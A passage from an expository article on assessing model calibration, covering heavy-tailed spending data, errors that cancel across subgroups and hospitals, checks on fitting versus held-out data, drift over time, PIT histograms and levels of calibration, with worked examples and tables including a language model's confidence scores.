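The lognormal distribution is not in the exponential dispersion family, so neither the bands nor the splitting test covers it, with or without the zeros. An analyst could take logarithms of the positive amounts and use the normal version of the bands, but this would check the average logarithm, not the average in dollars. The gamma version would understate the chance of extreme averages, because a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the spending example has a skewness of about 10, while the example's is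 about 49. Even for gamma outcomes, Delong and Wüthrich found that their test lost power as the dispersion increased.

The tests based on Lorenz and concentration curves don't assume a particular distribution, so in principle they cover lognormal amounts. But they rely on large-sample approximations, which for these data require more than 1,000 customers. The average of 1,000 amounts still has a skewness of 1.5, compared with 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential distribution.

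In *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) give intervals that work for any distribution with a finite mean, including the lognormal, as long as the order of the cases carries no information. They start with a range that should contain a new customer's spending, then add the customer to the data twice, once at each end of the range, and see how much the group's average or the isotonic curve changes.

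Each interval contains a prediction that is calibrated over repeated samples, but it doesn't show how far this sample's average may be from the true mean, as an error bar would. Suppose the new customer joins a group like the shop's top decile, making 1,000 in all, and the range is $0 to $970. Moving one customer across this range changes the group's average by only 97 cents, so the interval is 97 cents wide, while the standard error of that average is about $32. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel also prove that isotonic recalibration approaches the true means as the data grow, but their proof assumes errors with much thinner tails than the lognormal's.

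For the shop, simulation is the most direct method. Wang and colleagues point out that their model gives a whole distribution for each customer, not just a mean, so the analyst can simulate outcomes from these distributions to get a consistency bar for each decile. The accuracy of the bars depends on the model's estimate of σ. If the true value is 1.5 and the model estimates 1.3, the relative standard error in the top decile comes out at 11% instead of 15%.

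σ is easier to check than the spread in dollars, because taking logarithms reduces the influence of the largest amounts. With 400 spenders in a decile, the estimate of σ has a standard error of about 0.05, and an error of that size changes the 15% by only about one percentage point. This still assumes that the very largest amounts follow the lognormal curve, and 400 spenders are too few to check that.

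## What can a good-looking chart hide?

Predictions can be poor even when the points lie on the diagonal and there is enough data to rule out chance. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate will get a point on the diagonal. If a group covers a wide range of predictions, overestimates and underestimates within it can cancel. They can also cancel between different kinds of people who have the same prediction, and no way of grouping people by prediction will reveal this.

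### Errors that cancel between subgroups

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of a complication after surgery for each of 1,000 patients, half of whom smoke. The complication occurs in 40% of the smokers and 20% of the non-smokers, so 300 of the 1,000 patients have it and their point on the calibration plot lies on the diagonal. The model is calibrated, but it doesn't use information that would separate patients at high risk from those at low risk.

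This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose doctors give a preventive treatment to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 25%. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains how to evaluate such a rule by its net benefit: the number of treated patients who would have had the event, minus the number treated unnecessarily multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. With t = 0.25, each unnecessary treatment counts for a third of a useful one:

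| Patients treated | Useful treatments | Unnecessary treatments | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 300 | 700 | +67 |
| 500 smokers | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| 500 non-smokers | 100 | 400 | −33 |

Treating everyone is better than treating no one, but it harms the non-smokers on average, and treating only the smokers would be better still. Plotting the two subgroups separately shows the problem immediately, with one point at 40% and the other at 20%. (The points for small subgroups are noisy, so they need error bars.)

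Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found errors cancelling in the confidence scores of Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses from a list of answers. They tested it on 1,065 synthetic questions, using another language model's labels as the correct answers:

| Type of question | Questions | Mean confidence | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
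|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from 3–5 options | 681 | 63.3% | 68.7% | −5.4 points |
| Choice from 12 options | 270 | 94.7% | 72.2% | +22.5 points |
| Score with 3–5 levels | 89 | 66.7% | 58.4% | +8.3 points |
| Yes or no | 25 | 84.3% | 96.0% | −11.7 points |
| All | 1,065 | 72.1% | 69.4% | +2.7 points |

The plot for all questions combined lies close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.073. The average ECE of the four question types is about twice as high, at 0.143. Chance could explain the errors for the two smallest types, but not the large error for questions with 12 options.

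Khan and Misri tried to correct the pooled scores with temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It divides their logarithms by one number (the temperature), then converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. Using a single temperature for all the questions worsened calibration, raising the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.173, because the two largest question types needed corrections in opposite directions. Using a separate temperature for each type lowered the pooled ECE to 0.039.

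The cancellation also matters to someone who wants to accept only answers that are likely to be right. With a target of 10% wrong answers, a single cut-off on the original scores accepted 6.9% of the answers. A separate cut-off for each type accepted 45.4%, and about 10% of those were wrong.

Results for a single question type can still hide differences between languages. Among questions with three to five options, Laya's confidence was 22 points too low in Japanese and 15 points too high in Arabic. Each language had only about 27 of these questions, so part of this gap is probably due to chance.

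### Patients from different hospitals

Hospitals are natural subgroups to check because their patients and methods differ. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* tests ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, on 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. After the researchers combined data from a few small hospitals, the share of malignant tumors ranged from 16% to 72% across centers. The pooled curve shows that the predicted risks were too low overall, but not how much the error varied between centers.

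The paper compares three ways to draw a curve that takes the hospitals into account:

- The first divides each hospital's patients into groups by predicted risk, then averages the corresponding groups across hospitals.
- The second fits a smoothed curve in each hospital, then averages the curves at 100 predicted risks, giving more weight to the more precise ones.
- The third fits all the hospitals in one model, which pulls each hospital's curve towards the average. The pull is strongest for hospitals with little data.

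The paper recommends the second method, with splines, for the overall curve and the third for the curves of individual hospitals. In simulations, both came closer to the true curve for an average hospital than a pooled curve that ignored the hospitals.

The overall curve has two intervals around it. The confidence interval shows how precisely the data determine the curve for an average hospital. The prediction interval shows where the observed frequency might lie in a new hospital, so it stays wide if hospitals differ, even when each has many patients. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the model needs the prediction interval, but in the simulations prediction intervals were often too narrow, especially for predicted risks far from the base rate.

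The paper advises against calling a model "well calibrated" based on the average curve alone. A model that overestimates risk on average may still underestimate it in some hospitals.

### Charts drawn on the fitting data

A chart can also look good because it uses the data the model was fitted to. If a least-squares regression has an intercept, its errors on that data average zero and are uncorrelated with every predictor, because otherwise changing the coefficients would reduce the squared error. The fitted values are a weighted sum of the predictors, so the errors are uncorrelated with them too. Regressing the outcomes on the fitted values therefore gives a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of zero, as it would for calibrated predictions. The fitting method guarantees this result, however badly the model will do on new cases.

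Suppose an analyst uses regression to predict the spending of 100 customers from 50 columns of random numbers. On average, the regression will explain about half (50/99) of the variation in spending. The line through the plot of outcomes against fitted values will be exactly the diagonal. For new customers, the true slope is zero, because the random numbers are unrelated to spending.

A bad chart on the fitting data is still evidence of a fault in the model. Only the best-fitting straight line has to match the diagonal, so the decile averages can still bend away from it, which would suggest that the model needs a curved term.

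Other methods have similar guarantees. An ordinary logistic regression has a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on the data it was fitted to. Gneiting and Resin show that the same reasoning applies to regressions for medians and other quantiles, so when a median regression includes an intercept, about half of the outcomes it was fitted to fall above its predictions and half below.

An overfitted model's predictions are usually too extreme on new data. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a logistic regression for coronary artery disease, fitted to 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centers. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, its calibration slope was 0.63 and its intercept was −1.04, so the predictions were too extreme and, on average, too high. Overfitting may not be the only reason, since the Innsbruck patients also differed from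 the original ones.

### Recalibrating and checking on one sample

The same problem returns when an analyst corrects the predictions and then checks them on the data used for the correction. After isotonic regression, for example, the corrected predictions match those outcomes perfectly. Khan and Misri measured how misleading this is by splitting their questions into five parts, fitting each correction on four and applying it to the fifth. They repeated this with ten random splits. The table gives the average ECE of the four question types, which was 0.143 before correction:

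| Correction, fitted separately for each type | Checked on the same questions | Checked on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Eight groups | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.074 |

The two methods that look perfect on the questions used to fit them are worse than Platt scaling on held-out questions. They are also less reliable than their average errors suggest, since isotonic regression had an error of 0.108 on one split. Temperature scaling fits only one number for each type, so its error hardly changes.

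Random splits can still be too easy a test, because similar questions end up on both sides of the split. When Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six of their seven question sets and applied them to the seventh, the error was 0.099, compared with 0.073 for a random split, and the correction increased the error on two of the seven sets. If a model will be used in new hospitals, it makes sense to hold out whole hospitals in the same way.

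### Change over time

A chart describes the whole period its data come from, so it can hide changes within that period. Suppose a model gives a 30% risk to 1,000 patients in each of two years, and the event happens to 36% of them in the first year and 24% in the second. If both years are plotted together, the point falls on the diagonal, even though the model overestimates the risk in the second year. A separate plot for each year would show this.

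An accurate model can become inaccurate when conditions change, even if the model itself stays the same. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues mention models that predict whether in vitro fertilization (IVF) will lead to a live birth. European clinics have been transferring fewer embryos at a time, and better freezing methods have let them store more embryos for later. Khan and Misri cite a 2026 study by Santillana in which a triage model's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as conditions changed.

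The remedy is to keep checking recent cases and update the model when necessary. The simplest update corrects the overall level of the predictions by changing only the intercept. Refitting the whole model can correct more, but it needs more data. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) warn in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that flexible corrections can overfit, so the updated model also needs to be checked on fresh cases.

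### The right mean with the wrong spread

A decile chart compares averages, so it can't show whether a model predicts the right range of outcomes. Suppose a model predicts that each of 1,000 customers will spend between $90 and $110, with a mean of $100. Half spend nothing and half spend $200. The average is right, but every customer's spending is outside the predicted range. This matters to a company that uses the range to plan for bad years, such as an insurer deciding how much to hold in reserve. Yes-or-no forecasts don't have this problem, because the probability of the event determines the whole distribution.

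The usual check for a whole predicted distribution is the probability integral transform (PIT). A case's PIT value is the probability the model gave to outcomes no larger than the actual one. If the model gave a 70% chance of spending $50 or less and the customer spent $50, the value is 0.7. When the predicted distributions are right, a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of their predicted distributions, so a histogram of the PIT values is flat, apart from chance variation. A hump in the middle means that the predicted distributions are too wide, and a U shape means that they are too narrow, as in the earlier example, where all the values are 0 or 1.

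PIT values need an adjustment when many outcomes are zero. If the model gives everyone a 60% chance of spending nothing, every customer who spends nothing has a PIT value of 0.6. The analyst instead gives each of these customers a random value between 0 and 0.6, which makes the histogram flat if the predictions are right.

With this adjustment, we can use the histogram to check σ in the zero-inflated lognormal model. Suppose 40% of customers spend something and the true σ is 1.5, but the model's estimate is 1.3 and everything else in it is right. Then 3.1% of the PIT values are above 0.98, instead of the expected 2%. Among 1,000 customers, that is about 31 instead of 20, a gap of 2.4 standard errors. The same mistake makes the predicted mean 24% too low, but that gap is only 1.6 standard errors because average spending across 1,000 customers is so noisy.

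### Passing one check and failing another

A PIT histogram pools all the cases, so it can be flat even when the predictions at some levels are miscalibrated. Quantile calibration checks each level of prediction separately. Among customers with a predicted 90th percentile of $300, for example, 90% should spend $300 or less, and the same must hold for every other percentile and amount.

Gneiting and Resin give an example of a forecaster who passes the PIT check but fails the others. Each outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 around a center μ, which varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin before each forecast. The forecast is an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted up by 1.5 if the coin lands heads, or down by 1.5 if it lands tails.

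The forecast mean is therefore 0.75 too high on heads and 0.75 too low on tails. These distortions cancel, so the PIT histogram is exactly flat and the overall average is right. But a high forecast is more likely to follow heads than tails, so when the forecast mean is 1.5, the outcomes average only about 0.89. A decile chart or a check of quantile calibration would show this error.

Forecasts can also be quantile calibrated without having a flat PIT histogram. In another of Gneiting and Resin's examples, such forecasts are for an outcome with only three possible values, and the four quarters of the histogram contain 25%, 20%, 30% and 25% of the cases. Quantile calibration does imply a flat histogram when the predicted distributions are continuous, have no gaps and cover the same range. The predicted distribution of spending has a jump at zero, so it needs both checks. Gneiting and Resin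 recommend starting with the PIT histogram and other pooled checks, then checking separate levels of prediction if the pooled checks reveal no gross errors.

### How much calibration to ask for

In defense of calibration plots, no chart can test every subgroup. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics give more than a million combinations, so most would contain no patients even in a study of 100,000. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms, just as checking many points on one plot does.

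This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but not a reason to skip subgroups altogether. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, which help in deciding how much to ask for:

| Level | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction equals the overall event rate | Compare expected and actual totals |
| Weak | The predictions are also neither too extreme nor too cautious on average | Calibration intercept and slope |
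| Moderate | Predictions match outcomes at every level of prediction | Calibration plot |
| Strong | Predictions match outcomes for every combination of the predictors' values | Not achievable in practice |

Mishra and colleagues note that each level implies the ones above it in the table. Calibration usually means the moderate level. The model that gave all the surgical patients a 30% risk is moderately calibrated, but if smoking is one of its predictors, it isn't strongly calibrated.

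The amount of data limits which level of calibration an analyst can check. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) consider it defensible to check only weak calibration in a small dataset. For a calibration curve, they cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. If 10% of patients have the event, a curve needs at least 2,000 patients, and separate curves for four equal subgroups need at least 8,000.

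Calibration plots for a few subgroups test more than moderate calibration but less than strong calibration. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues plot ADNEX's calibration separately by menopausal status and suggest checking minority groups to assess fairness. Analysts can define subgroups by variables the model doesn't use, but they should choose the subgroups in advance.

If the predictions are used for only one decision, the most important errors are those that put people on the wrong side of its threshold. Mishra and colleagues discuss a US guideline that recommended cholesterol-lowering statins for people with a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease above 7.5%. A predicted risk of 30% leads to the same recommendation as one of 40%. Mishra and colleagues prove that, among all corrections that keep patients in the same order, those calibrated at the threshold have the highest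 net benefit.

Hoessly gives two checks for this purpose. Using a model is better than treating no one if the event rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the rate among the remaining patients is below it. Applying the first check to subgroups would have exposed the problem with the surgical model, because the event rate among the non-smokers it selected was 20%, below the 25% threshold.
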